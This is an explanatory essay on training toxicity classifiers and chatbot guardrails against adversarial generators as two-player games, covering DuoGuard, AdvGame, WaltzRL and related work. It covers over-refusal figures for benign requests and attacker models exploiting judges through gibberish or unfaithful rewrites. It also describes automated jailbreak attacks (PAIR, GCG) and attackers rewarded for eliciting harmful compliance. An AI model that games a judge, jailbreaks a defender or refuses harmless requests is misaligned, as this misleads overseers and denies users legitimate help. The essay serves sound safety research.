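# Training toxicity classifiers against an adversarial text generator as a two-player minimax game

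## Toxicity classifiers, text generators and zero-sum games

A toxicity classifier is a model that takes a text and returns the probability that it is harmful. Harmful texts include threats, hate speech and requests for help with a crime. Developers usually train a classifier on texts that people have labelled toxic or benign. They can also train it against a second model, here called the generator, which is a language model rewarded for writing texts the classifier gets wrong. The classifier learns from those errors, the generator searches for new ones, and the cycle repeats. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this cycle as a two-player game and states a theorem that it converges. The paper's system is called DuoGuard.

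### What toxicity classifiers are for

Whoever runs the classifier picks a probability threshold, often 0.5, and decides whether the site hides texts that score above it or sends them to a human moderator.

Comment moderation is the older use of toxicity classifiers. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built its free Perspective API to help websites host less toxic forums and comment sections. Many platforms hurriedly adopted automated moderation at the start of the 2020 pandemic, and *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) treats it as permanent. Meta announced in March 2026 that it was rolling out more advanced AI systems to moderate its apps. Employees told the *Guardian* that the change came with deep cuts to the staff who review content (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

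A newer use of toxicity classifiers is to screen what a user types to a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. A classifier used this way is called a guardrail. It has to read every message, so developers tend to make it much smaller than the chatbot it protects. Perspective also came to be used with language models. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to measure the toxicity of their models' output and to cut harmful text from training data. Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and a declining need for a standalone tool.

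Toxicity classifiers are limited by gaps in their training data. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) point out in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* that most of them learn from human-written text from a single source, such as Twitter posts. The resulting models rely too heavily on individual words and flag comments that mention marginalised groups more often than they should. Deng and colleagues note that open safety datasets are plentiful in English but scarce in other languages. Even in English, there are few safe texts about sensitive subjects. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program means no harm, but a classifier that has rarely seen such questions can learn to treat the verb as a sign of danger. Relying on individual words in this way also lets through cruel remarks that contain no rude words.

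### Log loss and F1

Training needs a number that says how wrong the classifier was on each text. The usual choice is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label:

log loss = −ln(probability of the correct label)

A classifier's loss is 0.11 when it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label, and 2.30 when it assigns 0.1. For a benign text the correct label is "benign", so a toxicity score of 0.9 means the classifier assigns that label a probability of 0.1, and its loss is 2.30.

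Log loss has no upper limit (a probability of 0.01 on the correct label gives a loss of 4.61), so confident mistakes dominate the total. If a classifier puts 0.9 on the correct label for nine texts and 0.1 for a tenth, the average loss is about 0.33, and the tenth text accounts for about 70% of the total. Deng and colleagues use log loss as both the classifier's loss and the generator's reward, so the generator gets the most reward when the classifier is confidently wrong.

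Once training is over, researchers usually report a different number, the F1 score, which looks only at the final decisions. It combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It reached a precision of 85.29% and a recall of 81.53%, which give an F1 of 83.37%. Accuracy would be a poor measure on this data because about nine comments in ten are inoffensive, so a program that passed every comment would be right about 90% of the time without catching any offensive ones.

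### Language models as probability distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities. If the model gives the first word a probability of 0.5 and the second word, given the first, a probability of 0.2, the two-word text has a probability of 0.1. The model generates text by drawing at random from this distribution.

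In the game studied here the generator starts from a seed example, a real text with a known label, and writes a new text that is supposed to keep the label. The seed shifts the distribution: rewrites of an insult become likely and recipes do not. Training the generator means moving probability from some rewrites to others, and a measure of how far it has moved is useful. Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the standard one. For a distribution P and a reference distribution Q it is

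D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all texts x. Take a reference generator that chooses between two rewrites with probability 0.5 each, and a trained generator that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the trained generator from the reference is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, unlike an everyday distance. Swapping them in the same example gives 0.51. D(P‖Q) is also infinite if P gives any probability to a text that Q rules out. A generator with a penalty proportional to D(P‖Q) can therefore make rare texts common at a finite penalty, but the penalty becomes infinite if it gives any probability to a text that the reference generator would never write.

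### Matching pennies

A zero-sum game is one in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. The smallest interesting case is matching pennies. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins a penny if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. The matcher's payoffs are:

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
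| **Matcher shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. If the other player chooses heads, the matcher's best response is heads and the mismatcher's is tails. Rebrova (2022), in *Potential functions and Nash equilibria*, traces the players' choices as they take turns giving best responses. If the matcher starts on heads and the mismatcher on tails, the matcher switches to tails. The mismatcher then switches to heads, the matcher switches to heads, and the mismatcher switches back to tails. This returns them to their starting choices, so the four steps repeat forever.

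A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Matching pennies has no equilibrium if each player can only choose heads or tails outright, because one of them would always gain by switching. It does have one in mixed strategies, where each player chooses the probability of showing heads. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, the matcher's expected payoff is 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. When q is one half, both payoffs are zero, so the matcher can't gain by changing strategy. The same calculation applies to the mismatcher, so in equilibrium each player shows heads with probability one half.

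The equilibrium payoff of zero is also the game's minimax value. A player's minimax value is the most she can get when her opponent commits first to the strategy that limits her payoff the most. When each player must choose one side of the coin, going second is an advantage. *Zero-Sum Games* (Endriss, 2024) notes that a player who must show first gets −1 and a player who responds gets +1. Mixed strategies remove this advantage, because knowing that the opponent will toss a fair coin doesn't help a player guess how it will land. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that with mixed strategies, moving first or second gives a player the same expected payoff in any zero-sum game with finitely many actions. At every Nash equilibrium of such a game, each player's expected payoff equals her minimax value.

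An equilibrium can exist, though, without the players ever finding it. In matching pennies, allowing mixed strategies does not stop the loop. If the mismatcher shows heads 60% of the time, the matcher's best response is to show heads every time, and the mismatcher's best response to that is to show tails every time. Both responses overshoot the equilibrium, in which each player shows heads half the time.

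One remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's whole record instead of the latest move. In Endriss's example of matching pennies, both players start with heads, and after twelve rounds the matcher has shown heads five times and the mismatcher seven. Their moves still cycle, but each player's frequency of heads approaches one half. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play leads to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. Whether a classifier and a generator cycle or settle depends on the payoffs and their update rule.

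### Spam filters and paid attackers

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, because spammers respond to a working filter by altering their messages until it stops working. The adversary can alter spam but not legitimate mail, and each alteration reduces its payoff. In the paper's experiments, the adversary gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost 1 for each word it added, so it could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss.

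This game is not zero-sum, because the filter lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the run, for blocking a legitimate email, while the spammer gained nothing. Dalvi and colleagues could guarantee a Nash equilibrium only for a simplified version of the adversary's costs, and they thought computing one would generally be intractable. They built a filter on the assumption that the adversary plays its best response to an ordinary filter, and their filter corrects for that response.

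On a collection with 481 spam messages, with the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at 10, the ordinary filter missed 94. After the adversary added words, it missed all 481, while the corrected filter missed 93 against the same attack. This near-perfect recovery is due in good part to the set-up, which gives each side the other's costs and gives the filter the exact method the adversary uses to pick its changes. Even with that information, the correction was only partial when the adversary swapped words for synonyms, with the ordinary filter missing 408 messages and the corrected one 164.

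Dalvi and colleagues also let the filter and the adversary keep playing. The game never reached an equilibrium. Instead, the two sides cycled as in matching pennies, and the filter's score ended up alternating between two values. The adversary padded its spam with words typical of legitimate mail. After retraining on that spam, the filter stopped treating those words as signs of legitimate mail, so the adversary dropped them. Once the words were gone from spam, the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate mail, and the adversary started using them again.

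Fifteen years later, Dinan and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, used people as the adversary. They asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe, defining "offensive" as not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". The researchers collected 1,000 such messages, retrained the classifier on them, and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. Workers could score up to five points per round, with two attempts at each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6.

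The drop came mostly from the repairs. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one, but this added little difficulty because fewer than 1% of messages got past the newest classifier and were caught by the original.

Workers also used less profanity when they had to fool a classifier. It appeared in 18.2% of messages when the researchers simply asked for offensive ones, but in at most 2.6% in the adversarial rounds. The adversarial messages more often relied on figures of speech, negation or world knowledge to offend. Ordinary data lacks these hard cases, and training on them made the classifier better at catching them. On test messages from all three adversarial rounds, the classifier trained on the workers' attacks reached an F1 of 67.6%, against 41.8% for one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages.

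On the original Wikipedia comments, the repaired classifier caught more abuse but raised many more false alarms. Its recall rose from about 82% to 86%, while its precision fell from 85% to 71%. A likely reason is that all the hard cases were offensive. The safe examples came from a collection of friendly small talk, so the classifier saw few harmless texts that sound offensive. The classifier was also robust only to the kind of attack the rules allowed. When workers could reply within a conversation, where context can make an innocent sentence offensive, their average score went back up to 2.89.

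Deng and colleagues keep the rounds of attack and repair but replace the crowdworkers with a language model, whose reward is the classifier's log loss minus a penalty for diverging from the reference generator. The model can produce both benign and toxic texts in any language it handles. However, the crowdworkers also judged that their messages were offensive, whereas the generator's texts inherit the seed's label without this check.

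## How the contest is written as a game, and whether the players' goals are opposed

The game has two players, the classifier and the generator, which are separate models. The classifier's strategy is a probability of "toxic" for every possible text. The generator's strategy is a probability distribution over the new texts it might write, for every seed example and its label. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player's strategy is a single number, the probability of showing heads.

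### The payoff

Deng and colleagues score both players on one payoff. The generator's aim is to make it large and the classifier's is to make it small:

payoff = average of [ −ln p(y | x̃) ] − β × average of [ D(generator ‖ reference generator) ]

Here x̃ is the new text, y is the label of the seed it came from, and p(y | x̃) is the probability the classifier gives to that label. The first average is over the seeds and the texts the generator writes from each one, and the second is over the seeds alone.

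The first term is log loss. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference generator, weighted by β. The classifier cannot affect the penalty, so it minimises the payoff by minimising log loss on the generated texts, which is ordinary training.

The classifier minimizes log loss, while the generator maximizes log loss minus a penalty, so the game is not exactly zero-sum. Subtracting the same penalty from the classifier's loss makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's best choices, because the classifier cannot affect the penalty. Game theorists call the two games strategically equivalent.

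The label y in the first term is always the seed's label. Deng and colleagues define the generator as a model whose output "preserves the toxicity label" of its seed, but this is an assumption, because no term in the payoff depends on whether the new text deserves that label. If the generator turned an insult into a compliment, a failure called label drift, the classifier would be penalized for correctly calling the compliment benign.

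### The three-text game

The payoff is easier to follow in a three-text game, where the generator can write only text A, B or C. A is plainly toxic, C is plainly benign and B is ambiguous. B might be "You'll get what you deserve", which can be a threat or encouragement depending on the conversation.

Toxic and benign seeds are equally likely. The reference generator turns a toxic seed into A with probability 0.8 and into B with probability 0.2. It turns a benign seed into C with probability 0.6 and into B with probability 0.4. The penalty weight β is 1.

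Each text inherits its seed's label, so B counts as toxic when it comes from a toxic seed and as benign when it comes from a benign one. The classifier's only input is the text, so it has to give B the same score both times. A is always labeled toxic and C is always labeled benign, because the reference generator never turns a benign seed into A or a toxic seed into C, and the KL penalty would be infinite if the trained generator did.

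Take a classifier that puts the probability of "toxic" at 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C. Its log loss is 0.105 on A and C and 0.693 on B. Against the reference generator, its average loss is 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.223 on toxic seeds and 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.340 on benign ones, or 0.28 overall. The generator can raise that figure by writing B more often, at a price:

| Generator | Toxic seed becomes B | Benign seed becomes B | Log loss | KL divergence | Payoff |
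|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Writes B slightly more often | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Always writes B | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.26 | −0.57 |

Always writing B gives the classifier the most trouble, but the penalty is nearly twice the log loss. The small shift pays.

### Generative adversarial networks

The best-known game between a generator and a classifier is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained one model to produce images and a second, the discriminator, to tell those images from real ones. They compare the first to counterfeiters and the second to the police. If D(x) is the probability the discriminator gives to x being real, the payoff is

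V = average of ln D(x) over real data + average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated data,

which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises. The best discriminator against a given generator compares how common x is in the two sources. An image three times as common among the real ones as among the generated ones gets a score of 0.75. At equilibrium the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, and the discriminator can do no better than answer one half for every image.

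In the toxicity game, the generator writes both toxic and benign text, and the classifier has to tell the two apart. It doesn't have to judge whether a machine wrote the text. A GAN rewards its generator for resembling real data, but log loss on toxicity labels gives a generator no reason to write like a person. The generator gets the same reward for a fluent sentence as for nonsense if the classifier is equally wrong about both. The KL penalty therefore has to push the generator towards ordinary text, but it does this by keeping the output close to the reference generator's writing, which may or may not resemble what people post.

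The two games share a reward. For a generated image, 1 − D(x) is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct answer, so a generator that minimises ln(1 − D(x)) is maximising the discriminator's log loss. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this reward is almost flat early in training, when the images are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them. They suggested that the generator should maximise ln D(x) instead, which is much more sensitive to small improvements. Doubling D(x) from 0.001 to 0.002 changes ln(1 − D(x)) by about 0.001 but ln D(x) by 0.69. With this change, the two players' payoffs no longer sum to zero, but the resting point of the game stays the same.

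The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs says the zero-sum version is of interest mostly because it is easy to analyse. Separate cost functions make the game different only if they change a player's best choice. *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes a GAN whose generator has its own cost but which is still strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

### The objection from spam filtering

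Doubts about zero-sum models of classification predate chatbots. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) point out that a fraudster who sends phishing emails wants profit, while the email provider wants a high detection rate with almost no false alarms. These goals conflict, but they are not exact opposites. A filter built for an adversary who wants to do it as much damage as possible prepares for attacks that nobody would bother to make, and it may do worse than necessary against real ones.

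Brückner and colleagues instead give each player its own cost function. The sender's cost combines a loss that depends on how the filter classifies the mail with a penalty for changing the mail. The cost for Deng and colleagues' generator has the same two parts, log loss and the KL penalty. Unlike Deng and colleagues, Brückner and colleagues let the sender and the filter weigh messages differently and use different loss functions.

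Games with separate payoffs can have several equilibria, and if each player picks a strategy from a different one, the combination may be arbitrarily bad for both. To avoid this, Brückner and colleagues worked out conditions under which there is only one equilibrium. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and all of these equilibria give the same payoff.

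The objection to a game like DuoGuard's has to be that a generator with this payoff prepares the classifier for the wrong opponents. It can't be that the payoff misdescribes the generator, because the generator is a training tool whose aim is whatever reward the researchers choose. A spammer, by contrast, has aims before anyone models him, so a model can get them wrong.

Deng and colleagues' generator works on both harmful and harmless comments, so half of the contest has no counterpart among real attackers. People who want to post abuse try to make it look harmless, but hardly anyone writes harmless comments hoping a filter will block them. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) describes an earlier model, by Dritsoula and colleagues, that accounts for this difference. Its game is nonzero-sum, and the attacker acts only on the harmful class while the other class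 stays random.

Having the generator also look for harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags is probably worthwhile, even though no real opponent does this. When Dinan and colleagues' crowdworkers supplied only offensive hard cases, the repaired classifier raised many more false alarms, and finding harmless hard cases directly addresses that problem.

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) trains a detector against agents that carry out influence campaigns. It models the contest as a general-sum game, in which the players' payoffs need not sum to zero.

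### AdvGame and the problem of nonsense

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed recent case against zero-sum training. It trains two language models together in a system called AdvGame. The attacker rephrases a harmful or benign seed request, and the defender, a chatbot, answers the rephrased version. The defender should comply if the seed is benign, but if the seed is harmful, it should deflect by giving safe information on a related subject. A third model judges which of two replies is better.

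The simplest reward for the attacker would be the opposite of the defender's reward. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. A chatbot that replies with gibberish has neither complied nor deflected, so it fails on both kinds of seed. The attacker can therefore succeed by confusing the chatbot, without getting harmful help out of it. The defender then practices mostly against confusing prompts and gets little practice against attacks that elicit harmful help.

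Their solution is to pay the attacker for one particular failure:

| Seed | Defender's reward is for | Zero-sum attacker's reward is for | AdvGame attacker's reward is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | deflecting | any failure to deflect | complying |
| Benign | complying | any failure to comply | deflecting |

With these rewards, the attacker gains nothing by producing gibberish. To be rewarded, it has to make the defender treat a harmful request as benign or a benign one as harmful.

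The judge sees the seed and the replies but not the rephrased request, so that the attacker can't use the request to manipulate the judge. This opens a second loophole, because the attacker could replace a benign question with a benign one about something else. The defender would answer properly, but the answer would look like a deflection to the judge. Paulus and colleagues added a check that the rephrased request is faithful to the seed. A faithful request always beats an unfaithful one, whatever reply it produced.

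They compared AdvGame with an earlier zero-sum system in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The figures below are percentages for the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B. WildJailbreak is a collection of harmful and benign requests. PAIR and GCG are automated attacks on the chatbot under test. PAIR writes readable prompts, and GCG produces unreadable strings.

| Training | Harmful replies on WildJailbreak | PAIR succeeds | GCG succeeds | Benign WildJailbreak requests answered |
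|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 69.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 100.0 |
| Zero-sum, one shared model | 41.1 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 98.4 |
| AdvGame, judge scores each reply | 22.3 | 15.0 | 32.9 | 93.6 |
| AdvGame, judge compares replies | 8.5 | 7.2 | 25.3 | 94.4 |

AdvGame's best version is far safer than the zero-sum system against readable attacks, with a small increase in refusals of benign requests. The increase was larger on a second chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of benign requests answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. With the zero-sum system, that share fell to 72.8%.

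These results are weaker evidence about the zero-sum assumption than the gap suggests, because AdvGame also uses two separate models and its best version replaces scores with comparisons. The version with scores is the closest match to the zero-sum system, but it still differs in both the reward and the separation of the models. The main ablations test whether to train the attacker, which kind of judge to use and how to generate the training texts. None of them changes the attacker's reward from inverted to swapped while keeping everything else fixed. The argument about gibberish is plausible, but Paulus and colleagues support it more by reasoning than by measurement.

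Others have kept the zero-sum reward for chatbots. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) converts a judge's score from 1 to 5 into complementary rewards for attack and defence. The stated reason is that this stabilises training and rules out degenerate solutions in which both rewards rise together. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) prove that their adversarial and defensive agents converge to a Nash equilibrium under what they call mild assumptions.

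In *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus when the attacker formats its output correctly. The defender can't affect this bonus, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one, for the same reason that DuoGuard's is.

MAGIC's scoring also suggests that the gibberish problem comes from how a judge treats nonsense, and that not every zero-sum reward has it. The defender gains or loses points for whether its reply is safe and whether it was right to refuse or answer. Suppose the judge labels gibberish as safe and as not a refusal, which seems the natural reading. On a harmful request, gibberish then loses the defender points only for failing to refuse, while a harmful answer loses points on both counts. On a benign request, gibberish loses no points. The attacker therefore gains more from a harmful answer than from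 gibberish, even with a reward that is the negative of the defender's.

### WaltzRL and cooperation

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove the opposition between the players. Their system, WaltzRL, has a conversation agent that answers the user and a feedback agent that reads the draft answer and suggests changes. The conversation agent gets a reward of 1 when its answer is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is the change in the conversation agent's reward after the feedback, which is 1 if the advice turns a bad answer into a good one and −1 if it spoils a good answer. Zhang and colleagues call the game positive-sum because both players do well together.

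In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the method cut the share of unsafe replies from 26.5% to 3.7%, averaged over three sets of attacks. It also cut the share of refusals from 25.7% to 7.6%, averaged over two sets of harmless but sensitive requests. Training the conversation agent alone on the same reward gave 12.2% unsafe replies and 8.6% refusals, so the second agent helped mainly with safety. Putting a guardrail on the untrained chatbot cut unsafe replies to 9.0% but raised refusals to 29.8%, because a guardrail can only block an answer, not improve it.

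WaltzRL takes its attack prompts from a fixed collection instead of training an attacker, so its experiment doesn't show whether cooperation beats a zero-sum contest. The method also needs an answer that a second model can revise, whereas a toxicity classifier returns only a probability.

One of Zhang and colleagues' side experiments is closer to the classifier's situation, because the feedback agent also has to label each draft as unsafe, as an unnecessary refusal, or as neither. When the agent was rewarded for improving the answers, regardless of whether its labels were correct, its labels became less accurate during training, even though its advice was still useful. They restored the accuracy by rewarding improvement only when the labels were correct.

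The developers could make the game cooperative by rewarding the generator for how much its texts improve the classifier on a separate set of human-written examples. This reward would reflect what they want from the generator better than the classifier's errors do. However, they would have to retrain the classifier to score each batch of texts, whereas log loss is available as soon as the classifier has processed a text.

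### What changes when the defender only labels

AdvGame's main objection does not hold when there are only two labels. A chatbot can fail in many ways, such as by producing gibberish, but a classifier can fail on a toxic text only by calling it benign, and any probability it takes from "toxic" goes to "benign". Rewarding the generator for any failure is therefore the same as rewarding it for the specific failure that Paulus and colleagues want. For DuoGuard, inverting the reward and swapping it produce the same ranking of texts, because on a toxic seed both rewards rise as the classifier's toxicity score falls.

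The generator can also write nonsense. A string of random words may get a low toxicity score, and if it came from a toxic seed, it inherits the label "toxic" and earns a high reward. The KL penalty handles this problem better than it handles the others. Suppose the reference generator writes nonsense one time in a thousand, and the classifier gives the inherited label a probability of 0.01 on nonsense and 0.9 on ordinary rewrites. A generator that wrote nonsense half the time would raise the average log loss by about 2.25. With β at 1, the KL penalty would be about 2.76, which outweighs that gain. With β at 0.5, the penalty would be half as large and the generator would come out ahead, so the penalty discourages nonsense but doesn't rule it out.

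Paulus and colleagues use a KL penalty for the same purpose. They accept that an unrestricted attacker might prepare the defender for more kinds of attack, but the space of all possible strings is too large to search, so the penalty keeps the attacker close to readable text. Their results suggest that this leaves the defender less prepared for unreadable attacks. GCG's unreadable strings succeeded against the best AdvGame defender 25.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for PAIR's readable prompts. A toxicity classifier trained this way may have a similar weakness against text that users write but the reference generator rarely produces, such as slurs misspelled to get past a filter.

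In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) object to the zero-sum formulation for classifiers in particular. They study image classifiers and attackers who make tiny changes to the image. Both players care about the number of wrong decisions, but each decision counts as either 0 or 1, which gives gradient-based training no useful gradient, so researchers use log loss instead. This substitution is sound for the defender, because lowering an upper bound on the errors limits the errors themselves, but not for the attacker, who can raise the bound without causing any errors.

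With ten classes, for example, a classifier might give the correct class a probability of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. It classifies the image correctly, with a log loss of 1.66. On another version of the image, it might give the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. It then classifies the image incorrectly, but its log loss is only 0.71. An attacker that maximises log loss would pick the first version and miss the error. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker should instead maximise the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus that of the correct class, while the defender still minimises log loss.

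The example needs more than two classes. With two, the log loss is above 0.69 exactly when the correct label has a probability below one half, so at the usual threshold the classifier misclassifies all the texts above that figure and no others. Robey and colleagues' gap also ranks the rewrites of a seed in the same order as the log loss does. Even at a different threshold, if the classifier misclassifies any rewrite of a seed, it misclassifies the one with the highest log loss.

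A weaker form of the objection still holds. Because log loss gives confident mistakes extra weight, the generator's reward is almost six times as large for a text on which the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 as for one on which it gives 0.45. But a site that hides comments above a threshold would count each of them as one mistake.

Deng and colleagues' payoff gives equal weight to blocking a harmless message and missing a threat, though the two errors rarely matter equally to whoever runs the classifier. Developers could change the weights and keep the game zero-sum, provided they changed them for both players.

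The most serious objection to training a toxicity classifier this way is that the generator can escape detection by removing what made the seed toxic. AdvGame's faithfulness check addresses this. The KL penalty is a poor defence, because a polite rewrite of an insult may be quite likely under the reference generator. Paulus and colleagues use a KL penalty and still found they needed the check.

Several other chatbot systems use similar safeguards. *CHASE* (2026) warns against simply adding a reward for getting past the defender to a reward for keeping the seed's intent, since the attacker can then trade one for the other. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) multiplies a reward for the attacker's prompt by a faithfulness score, so a prompt that abandons the original objective earns close to nothing from that reward, however fluent it is. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized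 Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) sets the attacker's whole reward to zero when the prompt is not similar enough to the seed.

The KL penalty is the kind *CHASE* warns about. It is subtracted from the reward, and a confidently wrong classifier can make the reward large enough to outweigh it. It also measures distance from the reference generator's output distribution rather than from the seed's meaning.

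## The classifier's best response

If the generator is fixed and the classifier can give any score to any text, the classifier's best response is the set of scores with the lowest average log loss on the generator's texts. Deng and colleagues derive these scores in their appendix. The best score for each text is the share of its total probability that comes from toxic seeds.

### Deriving the posterior

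Two random draws produce each example. The first picks a seed with its label, and the second picks the text the generator writes from that seed. Let t be the probability that the seed is toxic and the generator turns it into a particular text x̃, and let b be the same probability for benign seeds. Of all the draws that produce x̃, the share with the label "toxic" is

s = t / (t + b).

This share is the posterior probability of "toxic", meaning the probability of that label once the text is known.

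Because the classifier can score each text separately, it can minimise the loss one text at a time. If it gives x̃ a toxicity score of c, its expected log loss on x̃ is

−s ln c − (1 − s) ln(1 − c).

Adding and subtracting the loss at c = s splits this into two parts:

[ −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) ] + [ s ln(s/c) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − c)) ].

The first part is the entropy of the label. It doesn't depend on c, so no classifier can reduce it. The second part is the KL divergence between the true label probabilities, s and 1 − s, and the classifier's, c and 1 − c. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the loss has its unique minimum at c = s.

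A loss is strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise it, and *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) gives log loss as a standard example. Counting errors is not strictly proper. If a third of the copies of a text are labelled toxic and the threshold is 0.5, every score below 0.5 produces the same number of errors.

In the main text of Deng and colleagues' paper, the formula for this update mistakenly has argmax, which would make the classifier maximise its log loss. The sentence introducing the formula describes minimising the loss, and both the algorithm and the appendix have argmin.

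Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same formula for a GAN's discriminator, with real and generated images in place of toxic and benign seeds. A GAN's generator controls only one of the two quantities in the formula, because the real images are fixed. The generator in the toxicity game controls both t and b, so it can make a text ambiguous by writing it more often from either kind of seed.

### The best response in the three-text game

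Against the reference generator, with toxic and benign seeds equally likely, the best scores are:

| Text | Probability from toxic seeds (t) | Probability from benign seeds (b) | Best toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plainly toxic | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| B, ambiguous | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 1/3 |
| C, plainly benign | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0 |

(The convergence proof puts a floor under the classifier's probabilities, which would keep the scores for A and C slightly away from 1 and 0.)

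This classifier has no loss on A or C and an expected loss of 0.637 on B. B makes up 30% of the texts, so the average loss is 0.19. The classifier in the previous section, which scored A, B and C at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, had an average loss of 0.28. The difference of 0.09 is the earlier classifier's average KL divergence from the posterior. About 0.07 of that comes from its scores on A and C, which should have been 1 and 0, and only 0.02 from its score on B.

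The split also shows a weakness in the generator's reward, which counts the entropy and KL parts equally. On B, the cautious classifier's expected loss was 0.693, but 0.637 of that was entropy, which no classifier could have avoided. Its loss on A was only 0.105, all of it avoidable. The generator therefore got a larger reward for B, even though the classifier had less to learn from it. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) prefers KL divergence to log loss for measuring error because its minimum is zero. Rewarding the generator for the KL part alone would fix the problem, but it would require knowing the posterior, which the classifier is being trained to estimate.

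When the generator changes, the classifier's best response changes only on texts that can come from both toxic and benign seeds. Suppose the generator starts turning half of the toxic seeds into B, up from a fifth, and treats benign seeds as before. The best score for B rises from 0.33 to 0.56, so at a threshold of 0.5 the verdict changes from benign to toxic, even though the wording of B is the same. The scores for A and C don't change. Writing B more often doesn't by itself change its score. If the generator instead doubled B's original probability for both kinds of seed, the best score would still be 0.33.

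The best score for B also depends on the mix of seeds. If nine seeds in ten were benign, the best score against the reference generator would be about 0.05. A score of one third therefore reflects which seeds the developers collected and what the generator does with them. It doesn't mean that a third of readers would find B threatening.

The formula gives no score for a text that the generator never writes, because t and b are then both zero. Against a generator that always wrote B, the classifier could call A harmless without penalty, even though a deployed classifier has to deal with people who post A. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* avoids the same problem in GANs by assuming that every point has nonzero probability, and Deng and colleagues make a similar assumption in their proof.

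### When the generator has nothing to exploit

Suppose that every text has one true label, that the generator always preserves its seed's label, and that the classifier can be any function. Then no text can come from both kinds of seed, so every posterior is 0 or 1. A classifier that gives every possible text its true label has zero log loss, whatever the generator does. Only the KL penalty remains in the payoff, so the generator does best by staying at the reference generator.

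A perfect classifier would be ideal if the goal is to detect toxicity. In a GAN, where the goal is a good generator, a perfect discriminator is a failure because it may leave the generator no gradient to learn from, as *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) explains.

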